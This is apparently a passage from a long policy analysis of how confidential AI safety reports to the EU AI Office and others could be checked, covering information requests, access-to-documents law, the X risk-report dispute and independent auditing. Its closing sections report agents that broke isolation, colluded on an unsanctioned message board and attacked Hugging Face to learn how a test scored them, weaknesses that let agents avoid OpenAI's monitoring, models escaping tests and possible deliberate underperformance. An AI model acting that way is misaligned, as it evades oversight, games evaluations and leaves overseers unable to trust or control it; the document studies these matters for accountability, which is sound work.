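Confidential reporting protects people only if the regulator can find out when a report is wrong. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission demand a company's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A panel of 60 independent experts, which the AI Office can consult, may also ask the Commission to send a request.

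If the provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows such tests to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the expert panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and Article 78's confidentiality rules bind them too.

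The implementing regulation lets the Commission ask for access to everything the company's own employees can reach, including the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company can't see how the model is being tested. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. No journalist or academic has powers like these, which is probably the best argument for putting a regulator first.

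Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to comply with a request, but the official text has no such reduction.

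These fines complicate the argument that companies will be franker in confidence. The AI Office keeps a company's secrets, but it can also punish the company for what they reveal, so lawyers will presumably check a confidential report about as carefully as a public one. OpenAI admitted more losses of control to California's Attorney General than it had disclosed publicly, but the Attorney General had subpoena power, and OpenAI may have felt it had no choice. There is better evidence on candour from aviation and car safety than from AI.

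### The first requests

Sources disagree about when the AI Office sent its first requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August 2026, while a law firm's account on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote that weekend. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September and said it had written to more than 30 companies, which it didn't name.

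In October Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about twenty on copyright, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq gives a higher count for the copyright questions, more than 30 companies. Those companies had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

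The safety questions covered much of what a company would be reluctant to publish. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists them, drawing on an interview with Virkkunen:

- how the company stops people, or other AI systems, from stealing its models;
- how it protects the buildings and computers that house them;
- what access it gives to outside evaluators, and what it does about their safety recommendations;
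- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

A detailed public answer to the first two questions could help a thief. Publishing a company's response to an evaluator's recommendations seems unlikely to hurt anyone except a company that had ignored them. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work, which suggests it wasn't satisfied with existing practice, or at least wanted it to be more uniform.

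Article 91 gives model providers no option to decline the requests, even though they were headed "Simple request for information". A company may decline a "simple" request under a different part of the Act, which covers certain finished AI systems.

### Early access in the United States

The American government relies even more on confidentiality. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

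The events of that summer help explain why. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Next Web describes the White House as asserting control over who has access to the most advanced models.

The government can evidently act quickly without publishing a company's documents. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that, as of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework itself. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to pass, whether two companies get the same treatment, or whether officials hold a model back for safety or for some other reason. In Europe, critics can at least read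 the code and the law and argue about whether they are strict enough. Protecting trade secrets and keeping information from attackers are good reasons to withhold parts of a company's file, but much weaker reasons to withhold the standard that officials apply to every company.

### What a regulator's silence could mean

If the AI Office receives a model report and the public hears nothing more about it, the office may have checked the report and found it convincing. Its staff may also not have had time to read it properly, or may have found a problem and decided not to pursue it.

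The Commission has said little that would help outsiders tell these apart. When reporters asked about the models that had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, its spokesman said it took such events very seriously and was in close contact with the companies, but gave no details of the discussions. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, but declined to say which models it meant.

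Lack of staff could plausibly explain the AI Office's silence. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web, and in May five members of the European Parliament warned that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The office had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, before it could compel companies to cooperate.

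Fortune reported in July that the Commission had since begun to add 38 people. If they all worked on safety, the total would be about 78. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. These staff numbers make it risky to treat the AI Office's silence as approval, though they don't prove that it reads its files badly.

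The hardest problem for outsiders to detect would be capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue is a sensible way to learn about a complicated technology, and its use is not evidence that companies have captured the AI Office. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials in these dialogues are pressing a company hard or accepting its excuses.

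Companies can also end a dispute by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding and then declare that it need not act further. Christoph warns that if early dialogues produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them. Governments could also put pressure on the Commission. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google in July under a different law. If the Commission later went easy on an American AI company for the sake of trade, the public might see only another case without a decision.

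### What a regulator could publish

Supporters of confidential reporting can reply that the regulator should publish its own conclusions and keep the companies' documents secret. The simplest step would be to publish decisions and fines. Article 101 requires the Commission to inform the AI Board of fines "as appropriate", but neither that article nor the implementing regulation requires it to tell the public. By contrast, Article 80 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions, including the company's name and any penalty.

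The Commission may well publish its AI decisions anyway. The implementing regulation lets it ask companies to identify business secrets in a decision, which would be useful mainly if others were going to read the decision. Christoph argues that platforms began to take their duties under the Digital Services Act more seriously when they saw the Commission demanding information and publishing preliminary findings, though this is his interpretation of events rather than a measured effect.

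Published decisions would still leave out the cases that officials settle through dialogue, which may be most of them. The AI Office could fill part of this gap by publishing aggregate findings, such as how many model reports arrived late or how often companies rejected an evaluator's advice. But with only about ten companies in the safety group, a detailed breakdown might reveal which companies did what.

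The AI Office could publish figures about its own work without exposing any company's secrets. These could include how many model reports its staff had read in full, how many models they had tested and how long each review took. The figures would show whether the office was keeping up with its work, but not whether its judgements were sound.

To judge that, someone outside the AI Office has to see the evidence. The implementing regulation already allows this for companies facing a fine. Their outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's file without redactions, including papers from other firms, if they promise not to share the contents even with their client. The Commission could offer similar terms to reviewers chosen by the European Parliament, but the regulation doesn't give anyone a right to read the file on the public's behalf.

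## The case for letting any person request the documents

EU law lets people request individual documents from the AI Office, though nobody has a right to read its whole file on the public's behalf. Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law, applies to the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, which includes the AI Office. Supporters like this route mainly because it takes the decision about redactions away from the company. Officials must decide what to release, give legal reasons for anything they withhold, and defend those reasons if the requester complains or sues.

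The right works only against public bodies, so nobody can use it to make OpenAI or Google hand over a document.

### What the AI Office holds, and who may ask

An annex to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024) contains the detailed rules for requesting documents. Under the annex, the Commission has received a document if the sender intentionally delivered it. Documents that signatories must send in, such as model reports, meet this test automatically, and the rest meet it only once the AI Office has asked for them. As a side effect of the Office's requests of August 2026, members of the public could therefore at least ask for whatever companies sent in reply.

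Officials can also examine a model on the company's own computers. If they read a record there and take no copy, the public may have nothing to request. Officials could prefer to work this way for security reasons alone.

The Commission must also refuse a request that would require it to create a new document, for example by compiling information from several files. The AI Office could therefore decline to tell a journalist how many model reports had arrived late, unless someone there had already counted them.

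Any EU citizen, and any person or organisation based in a member state, may request the documents. An American academic living in California would need a colleague in the EU to make the request. Privacy International, a campaign group based outside the EU, met a similar limit when it complained about refused requests for merger documents. According to the group's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, found that the group had no standing but then opened an inquiry into the refusals on her own initiative.

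Applicants have to give their name and postal address, but the Commission may not tell the company who is asking. People have already begun to request documents about AI. Someone has used AsktheEU, a website for such requests, to ask the AI Office for the names of the researchers and other experts who contributed to the general-purpose code.

### A request for a model report, step by step

Suppose a researcher in Vienna asks for the full report on a company's newest model. The AI Office registers the request and searches for the relevant documents it held on that date. It has 15 working days to answer, and can take 15 more if the request is complex or large.

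Because the company wrote the report, the AI Office normally has to consult it on whether a legal ground for refusal applies. The company gets at least five working days to reply. Officials can skip the consultation if the answer is clear, such as when the company has already published the report. If the company doesn't reply, officials decide using the information they have.

Article 4 of Regulation 1049/2001 lists the grounds for refusal. Those most likely to matter for a model report protect:

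- public security, and the privacy of individuals;
- commercial interests, including intellectual property;
- court proceedings;
- the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits;
- the institution's own decision-making.

A passage explaining how testers got a model to help with a weapon would probably fall under the public security ground for refusing a request. New scaling laws and more efficient architectures, which companies report under Measure 7.5, would fall under commercial interests. A company's reasons for accepting a risk, or an outside evaluator's advice, would fit less clearly under any ground unless an investigation was under way.

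If a ground for refusal covers only some passages, the Commission must release the rest whenever blanking out those passages would be enough to protect the interest at stake, as the General Court (2026) restated in *Batchelor v Commission*. The researcher's most realistic hope is probably a report that still shows the test results and the company's reasoning, with the sensitive methods blacked out.

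The researcher can also argue that an overriding public interest outweighs the harm from disclosure. This argument can defeat any ground on the list except the protection of public security or privacy. General statements about transparency are not enough, because the General Court requires the applicant to show precisely how releasing these particular documents would serve the public. That is difficult for someone who hasn't read them. A researcher who could point to a known incident with the model, or to a contradiction in the company's public summary, would presumably have a better chance.

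After a refusal, the researcher has 15 working days to file a confirmatory application, which asks the Commission to reconsider. The Commission's Secretary-General decides, with the agreement of its Legal Service. The researcher can't add new documents to the request at this stage.

The rules allow up to six weeks for each of these two rounds, and some institutions overrun by months or years, according to the Ombudsman's remarks in The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudswoman calls for overhaul of outdated public access to documents law*. Requests that seem harmless can be delayed too. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s failure to take a final decision* (2025) concerned a request for the Spanish version of the Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices. The Commission missed its deadline, and the Ombudsman closed the case almost four months after the complaint,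 once the Commission had replied.

If the Commission refuses a second time, the researcher can go to the General Court or the Ombudsman. The court can annul the refusal, and the Commission must then make a new decision. The Ombudsman can inspect the document and recommend its release, but the Commission can ignore the recommendation.

The company has remedies too. If the Commission decides to release the report against the company's objection, it must warn the company and then wait ten working days. The company can use that time to ask the General Court to annul the decision and to block the release while the case is pending.

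A released document becomes available to everyone, and the Commission publishes it online. The Commission can't use this law to show a report to the researcher in Vienna while keeping it from a rival AI company. Officials therefore have to judge every passage as if a competitor had asked for it.

### Refusing a whole class of documents

Officials normally have to examine a document before they refuse to release it. EU courts allow an exception, called the general presumption of non-disclosure, for some classes of documents. The institution can assume that releasing a document in one of these classes would do harm, and refuse without examining its contents.

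The courts have accepted the presumption for files on State aid (government subsidies to companies), mergers, infringement cases against member states and anti-fraud investigations. In each area, special rules bind the Commission to secrecy and give outsiders no right to see the file. The courts reasoned that those rules would mean little if anyone could get the same papers through an access request.

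In December 2024 the Commission included its own list of documents presumed secret in Decision 2024/3080. The list is open-ended and has eleven entries, one of which covers competition cases, procedures under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, and "comparable administrative procedures". Anyone who wants a document on the list must show an overriding public interest in its release.

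The list doesn't mention the AI Act, which had become law earlier that year. The AI Office could still argue that its supervision of AI companies is a comparable procedure. That argument is at least plausible, because the Commission has the same power to demand information and impose fines under the AI Act as under the two laws on the list.

Privacy International objects that the Commission included those two laws without a supporting court judgment. An internal note from November 2024 said the list codified existing case law, but according to Privacy International, the note cited no judgment on either law. The group also reports that internal guidance tells staff to refuse some other types of document without assessing them individually, even though the courts have "not (yet)" recognised a presumption for them. Privacy International has a stake in this because the Commission used a presumption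 to refuse the group's own requests.

The list can't settle the question, because the Commission's internal rules must comply with Regulation 1049/2001 as the courts interpret it. Two legal challenges to the rules were before the General Court in November 2025, one of them brought by the environmental group ClientEarth.

### X's risk report

The most thorough dispute over the presumption under one of the new digital laws concerns X, formerly Twitter. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess each year how their services contribute to risks such as illegal content, disinformation and harm to children. They send a report of the assessment to the Commission and must publish it within three months of receiving an independent audit. They may remove confidential or dangerous details from the published version.

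The Commission received X's first report on 14 September 2023, and a journalist asked for it on 26 September. The Commission refused on 8 November, citing X's commercial interests. The journalist filed a confirmatory application the next day.

The Commission took more than seven months to answer it. Meanwhile, in December 2023, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X, partly on the basis of the report. In June 2024 it refused again, this time also citing the need to protect the investigation. An institution has to base its decision on the facts on the day it decides, so the delay gave the Commission a ground for refusal that didn't exist when the journalist applied.

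The journalist complained to the Ombudsman in September 2024, and the Ombudsman's staff inspected the report. In November the Ombudsman told the Commission that she thought the presumption was unreasonable. X published a redacted version of the report on 27 November, the last day the law allowed, and the journalist objected that "key parts" were missing.

In the *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* of 3 November 2025, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to assess the report individually, including the passages that X had blacked out. The Commission declined. On 7 May 2026, the Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* closed the case with a finding of maladministration. By then, more than two and a half years after the request, the journalist still had only the version that X had chosen to publish.

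The Commission mainly argued that its investigations of platforms resemble competition cases, because in both the companies under investigation can see the file and outsiders can't, officials are bound to secrecy, and the papers are likely to contain business secrets. The Ombudsman replied that the decisive difference is that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish these reports, whether or not the Commission is investigating. X could hardly expect an entire document to stay secret when the law required X to publish it.

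In its answer of March 2025, the European Commission also said that early release could discourage platforms from including some information in their reports. It feared that public reactions would interfere with the auditors' work. The Ombudsman pointed out that platforms have a legal duty to cooperate and risk fines if they don't, and that the Commission had itself published details of its investigation into X before the audit was finished.

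In its reply to the recommendation, the European Commission next argued that releasing a report before the platform did could deprive the platform of its right to remove confidential passages. If the platform didn't respond to a consultation, the Commission said, officials would have to judge highly sensitive material themselves and might face a lawsuit. The Ombudsman answered that access law already lets the Commission consult the company. If the Commission could refuse because a company might not respond, she wrote, it could never release any document written by an outsider. This seems right, and the Commission's own rules already set out what officials should do when a company doesn't answer.

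The journalist argued that the report would help people judge whether X was safe to use. Several public institutions in Europe had considered leaving the platform because of disinformation, and some had left. The Commission had said in March 2025 that how platforms handle such risks has a "particularly prominent public interest dimension". In its later reply, it said it had meant the platforms' own duty to publish. It now said that an interest in scrutinising a platform's compliance or understanding its risks was private, and that many private interests don't add up to a public one.

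The Ombudsman disagreed, because platforms can enable identity theft, sexual violence and violations of children's rights, which threaten society as well as the individual victims. The Commission's position is hard to accept, because it is difficult to think of a journalist's request that would qualify as public if a request to understand the risks of a service used by millions of people does not.

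The Ombudsman didn't find that any particular redaction was wrong. The Commission said it had not contested X's redactions, and it normally checks whether platforms have redacted too much. An individual assessment might therefore have released little or nothing more. But the Commission has not shared its assessment of X's redactions, so neither the journalist nor the Ombudsman could review it.

### What the General Court left undecided

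In *Batchelor v Commission*, decided on 25 February 2026, the General Court had an opportunity to rule on the presumption under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the market power of the largest platforms. The applicant, Edward William Batchelor, was a lawyer for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Commission had designated ByteDance a "gatekeeper", which brought extra duties, and ByteDance had sued to overturn the designation. The day after it sued, Batchelor asked for communications between two commissioners' offices and the officials who had worked on the designation.

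The Commission found 15 documents: three sets of minutes, eleven notes and a presentation. It refused to release any of them, arguing that release would harm both the court proceedings and its investigations. It relied on the general presumption for the claim about its investigations.

The General Court upheld the refusal on the first ground alone. The documents contained the Commission's preliminary views on questions that ByteDance was raising in court, so releasing them could have given the company an unfair advantage. The court therefore didn't need to consider the investigations ground, and it left open whether the presumption applies. It said the Commission had explained its reliance on the presumption in enough detail, but this concerned only the Commission's duty to give reasons.

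The judgment would probably make it harder to get the AI Office's own papers during a lawsuit. If an AI company challenged a fine, the Office could try to withhold its internal notes on that company's model report until the case ended. It would have a weaker case for withholding the report itself, because the report mainly reveals the company's position and the court was protecting the Commission's.

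The judgment's treatment of the public interest helps both sides. The court treated other companies' wish to know the Commission's reasoning as a private interest, but it accepted that transparency and good administration are public ones. These public interests weigh less for documents from administrative procedures, which would include an AI model report, than for documents from lawmaking. The court also said that an overriding public interest can be one of the principles behind the access law itself. An applicant can therefore rely on transparency, but needs specific reasons why it is especially important for the document in question.

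### How much of this applies to AI model reports

The Ombudsman's best argument in the X case is much weaker when applied to AI companies. The Digital Services Act requires a platform to publish its risk report without the sensitive passages, while the AI code requires a company to publish a summary at most. A company that sends the AI Office a full model report therefore has better grounds than X for saying it expected the document to stay confidential.

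The AI Act's procedural rules also look more like the secretive regimes for which the courts have accepted a presumption against disclosure. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under Article 8, a company can see the Commission's file on it only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings, and it may use the papers only for that case and related ones. It has no right to see the Commission's internal documents or correspondence with national authorities. A downstream company whose complaint led to a case may comment before the Commission drops the case, but the rules give neither that company nor the general public a right to see the file.

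In the X case, the Commission relied on two similar features of the Digital Services Act, which gives only the parties access to the file and imposes a duty of secrecy. It could make the same argument using Article 8 and the confidentiality duty in Article 78 of the AI Act. The Commission also argued that a platform's report became part of its case file as soon as it arrived, and that confidentiality was needed before, during and after an investigation. If the AI Office took the same approach, it would presume that every model report was secret from the day it arrived.

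Applicants would have some good replies. The procedural rules the European Commission adopted in July 2026 forbid disclosure of case documents only "in so far as" they contain business secrets or other confidential information. That wording suggests that officials should review documents passage by passage. The Ombudsman's points about consulting with companies and making an independent assessment would also apply, since they rest on Regulation 1049/2001, not the Digital Services Act.

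Her answer on candour needs some adjustment because the code is voluntary. A signatory that disliked the risk of disclosure could leave, but it wouldn't gain much secrecy, because the Act would still require it to answer the AI Office truthfully.

The AI code's weaker publication duty also makes access requests more valuable. A platform has to give the Commission reasons for each redaction in its public report, and the Commission checks them. Measure 10.2 of the AI code doesn't require either step. Someone who suspects that an AI company's summary leaves out a bad result has few ways to find out other than asking for the full report.

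Even a successful request could come too late to affect anyone's decision about using a model. New reports on the most capable models are generally due every six months, so a case as long as X's would outlast several versions. The Ombudsman raised a similar problem with requests to the Council for documents on the two digital laws. The Council eventually released the documents, but too late to be useful for public debate.

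The AI Office could shorten the process by asking for a redacted version with every model report, as the Commission already can once it has opened proceedings. Officials would still have to check the company's redactions, but they would already have a draft when a request arrived.

### Energy and water use

The law allows broader access to environmental information. The Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, gives the public a right to it, and a 2006 EU regulation applies the treaty to the EU's own institutions and lets people outside the EU make requests too. If the information relates to emissions into the environment, the regulation presumes that the public interest in disclosure overrides a company's commercial interests. This presumption doesn't apply to investigations.

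AI models use a great deal of electricity, so this right could in principle give people access to part of a company's file. Energy use is probably environmental information, but whether it counts as an emission is less clear, since most of the pollution comes from power stations. If it doesn't count, the applicant has to prove an overriding public interest in the usual way. That argument can fail even when the environmental stakes are obvious. In a March 2026 case summarised on the European Ombudsman's *Search inquiries* page, documents about a planned mineral extraction project contained some information on environmental impacts, but the Ombudsman decided that this wasn't enough to outweigh the company's commercial interests.

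The figure a person requests may also not exist. The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on their models' energy consumption, but the general-purpose code appears to exempt them in some circumstances. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman in October 2025 that the exemption for missing energy data violated the Act. The Commission had told him that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate, so it could not make the change he wanted.

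The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to address specific concerns about energy reporting and explain why it couldn't assess individual parts of the code. She closed the inquiry on 8 October. The result, announced in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), was encouragement rather than an order.

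The inquiry was about whether the code matches the Act, and nobody had asked for a document. But it matters for access, because a company that doesn't record its model's energy use has no figure to give the AI Office. An applicant can get the figure only if the company has measured it and the Office has asked for the Model Documentation that contains it.

The European Commission collects figures on data centres' energy and water use, but a 2024 EU rule forbids it to disclose them for individual sites. Privacy International, citing the journalism group Investigate Europe, reports that Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope had proposed nearly identical wording, which the Commission adopted almost word for word. Legal experts told Investigate Europe that the rule seemed to conflict with the Aarhus Convention.

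The public therefore gets only totals. Europe's data centres used 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about as much as Croatia and 26% more than the year before, according to the Commission figures in Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană este acuzată că ascunde consumul uriaș de energie și apă*. Their water use rose by 52%. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative nonprofit, says even these totals are too low because the underlying data are incomplete.

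Two of the Ombudsman's inquiries from July 2026 concern the Commission's refusal to release documents about data centres, one on their energy and water consumption and the other on lobbying. Lighthouse Reports has also complained to the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee, which was due to decide in November whether to take the case. A ruling against the EU could help people find out how much power and water a particular site uses. They might still not learn how much a particular model uses, because a data centre can run many models, each of which may also run in many other data centres.

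## The case for independent checking instead of more publication

A researcher who wins an access request can read the report the company wrote for the AI Office. If the company left out a failed test, or never ran the test, the full report may give no more sign of it than the public summary. Supporters of independent checking therefore worry less about who reads a document than about whether anyone outside the company has had access to the evidence behind it, such as the test logs, the code and the people who did the work.

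In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view. They want outsiders with secure access to non-public information to check whether a developer's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know from experience what companies let evaluators see, but their employers would probably gain from more auditing.

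They argue that publication alone isn't enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many of the important details confidential and interpreting those details takes expertise. They don't trust companies to check themselves either. A safety team may come under pressure to narrow a review or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule, and people who work closely together may stop voicing doubts. Outside testers working for the British and US governments have already found safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers fixed them before launch.

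Brundage and colleagues also expect public information to become less useful. Companies may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, where the public can't try them, and may publish less about the risks of others to avoid helping criminals. A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, and readers couldn't tell from its published score.

The obvious comparison is financial auditing, in which companies show their confidential accounts to auditors, and investors rely on the auditors' opinion without seeing the ledgers. But AI evaluators are still working out what standards to audit against, whereas accountants have already agreed on theirs. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply, and see auditing as an addition to regulation.

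### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" can cover very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much the auditors had to take on trust:

- At level 1, the best that evaluators had achieved by January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly vouch for one particular system.
- At level 2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company.
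- At level 3, they take still fewer assumptions for granted and verify more claims directly.
- At level 4, they can rule out the possibility that the company deceived them about anything important.

They recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even by their account, an audit can't currently rule out deception by a determined company.

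Auditors should get more access at higher audit levels. This can include the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect its secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises, or have an AI tool summarise it. An audit can go out of date within days or weeks if the company changes the system, so auditors should state the conditions under which their conclusions still hold.

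Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments used only public information and publicly available products. Companies that gave evaluators more access usually did so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely saw. These companies could influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the evaluators published. Access improved somewhat during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw "chains of thought", the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers.

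### What the EU code requires

Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice* requires independent external evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The company chooses them, but it may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without the evaluators' permission.

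A company can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model counts as "similarly safe or safer", which also exempts the company from publishing a summary. The second is when it searched early but found nobody qualified, for example after an open call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is sensible in a field with few evaluators, but a company might also get no applicants because it offered unattractive terms. The AI Office can question such a company, and it asked about outside evaluation in its requests of August 2026.

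Whether evaluators have a right to publish their findings depends on when they test the model. Appendix 3.5 gives evaluators who test before launch no such right. The company attaches their reports to the model report for the AI Office, as far as confidentiality duties allow, and the public summary can omit them. Measure 3.5 gives evaluators who test after launch the right to publish. The company also promises not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing their findings, if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. Cutting off a critic's access would presumably count as technical retaliation.

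These evaluators test models, but the code doesn't assign them the separate job of checking whether the company followed its own safety framework.

### Letting a regulator choose the outsiders

The Digital Services Act also gives selected people access to information the public can't see. Under Article 40, a researcher who wants a very large platform's internal data applies to a national regulator instead of the platform. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed who funds the work and can keep the data secure. The project must study the risks the platform poses to society in the EU, or what the platform does to reduce them.

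If the regulator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides.

Two features of this system would address common complaints about AI evaluations. The regulator decides who gets access and when that access ends, so a platform can't drop a researcher for publishing an unwelcome result. Researchers must also promise to make their results available to the public for free. The public gets the findings but not the underlying data, which is close to what supporters of AI auditing want.

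The system is less suited to finding out whether a company keeps its safety promises. A vetted researcher receives data to answer a question set in advance, and has no right to interview engineers or explore a company's code. The process is also slow for a field where a new model may replace the old one within months. The detailed rules for such requests only took effect in October 2025. The AI Act has no equivalent for academics, although the Commission can appoint outside experts to test a model on its behalf.

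### METR's August investigation

Two outside investigations of OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show what evaluators can find with more access. The first concerned the July attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

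They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the test calculated their scores than to steal the answers.

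The investigators could also check whether OpenAI had given them enough evidence, which someone reading a published report can't do. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, it provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back a third time and supplied a much larger one. They then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts, many of which had gaps, captured only slightly more than 90% of it.

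However, OpenAI set the scope and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of its own investigation. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, or take data directly from the company's systems. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires being able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour.

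Many transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The investigators' agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model misled them. More days on site would have helped, but probably not enough for people to check everything themselves.

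OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than 100. But the report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers know roughly how much to worry about the missing material, which they can't tell from a public summary under the EU code.

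### METR's October report

The second investigation covered the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on it, from 21 July to 11 August. The two investigators could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitoring system's settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several weaknesses that could have allowed agents to avoid monitoring.

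Although the investigators saw more this time, the public learned less. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the investigators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the investigators had not verified this.

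There are good reasons not to publish the details of a monitoring system's weaknesses, but it is harder to justify stopping evaluators from saying that something important is missing. METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future evaluations. According to The Straits Times, companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take valuable information to rivals.

The October exercise looks like assurance level 2 for access but level 1 for breadth, since it covered one system in one company. Neither investigation was a general audit of whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

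### Can an invited guest be independent?

Companies usually choose their evaluators, sometimes pay them, make them sign confidentiality terms, and can decline to invite them back. Refusing payment removes only part of this dependence. METR took no fee for the August investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis, and it still relies on companies to let it in.

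The best evidence that this matters is the investigators' own account. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after a serious incident, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, though they stand by their conclusions. Few evaluators are this candid, and others may feel the same pressure without mentioning it.

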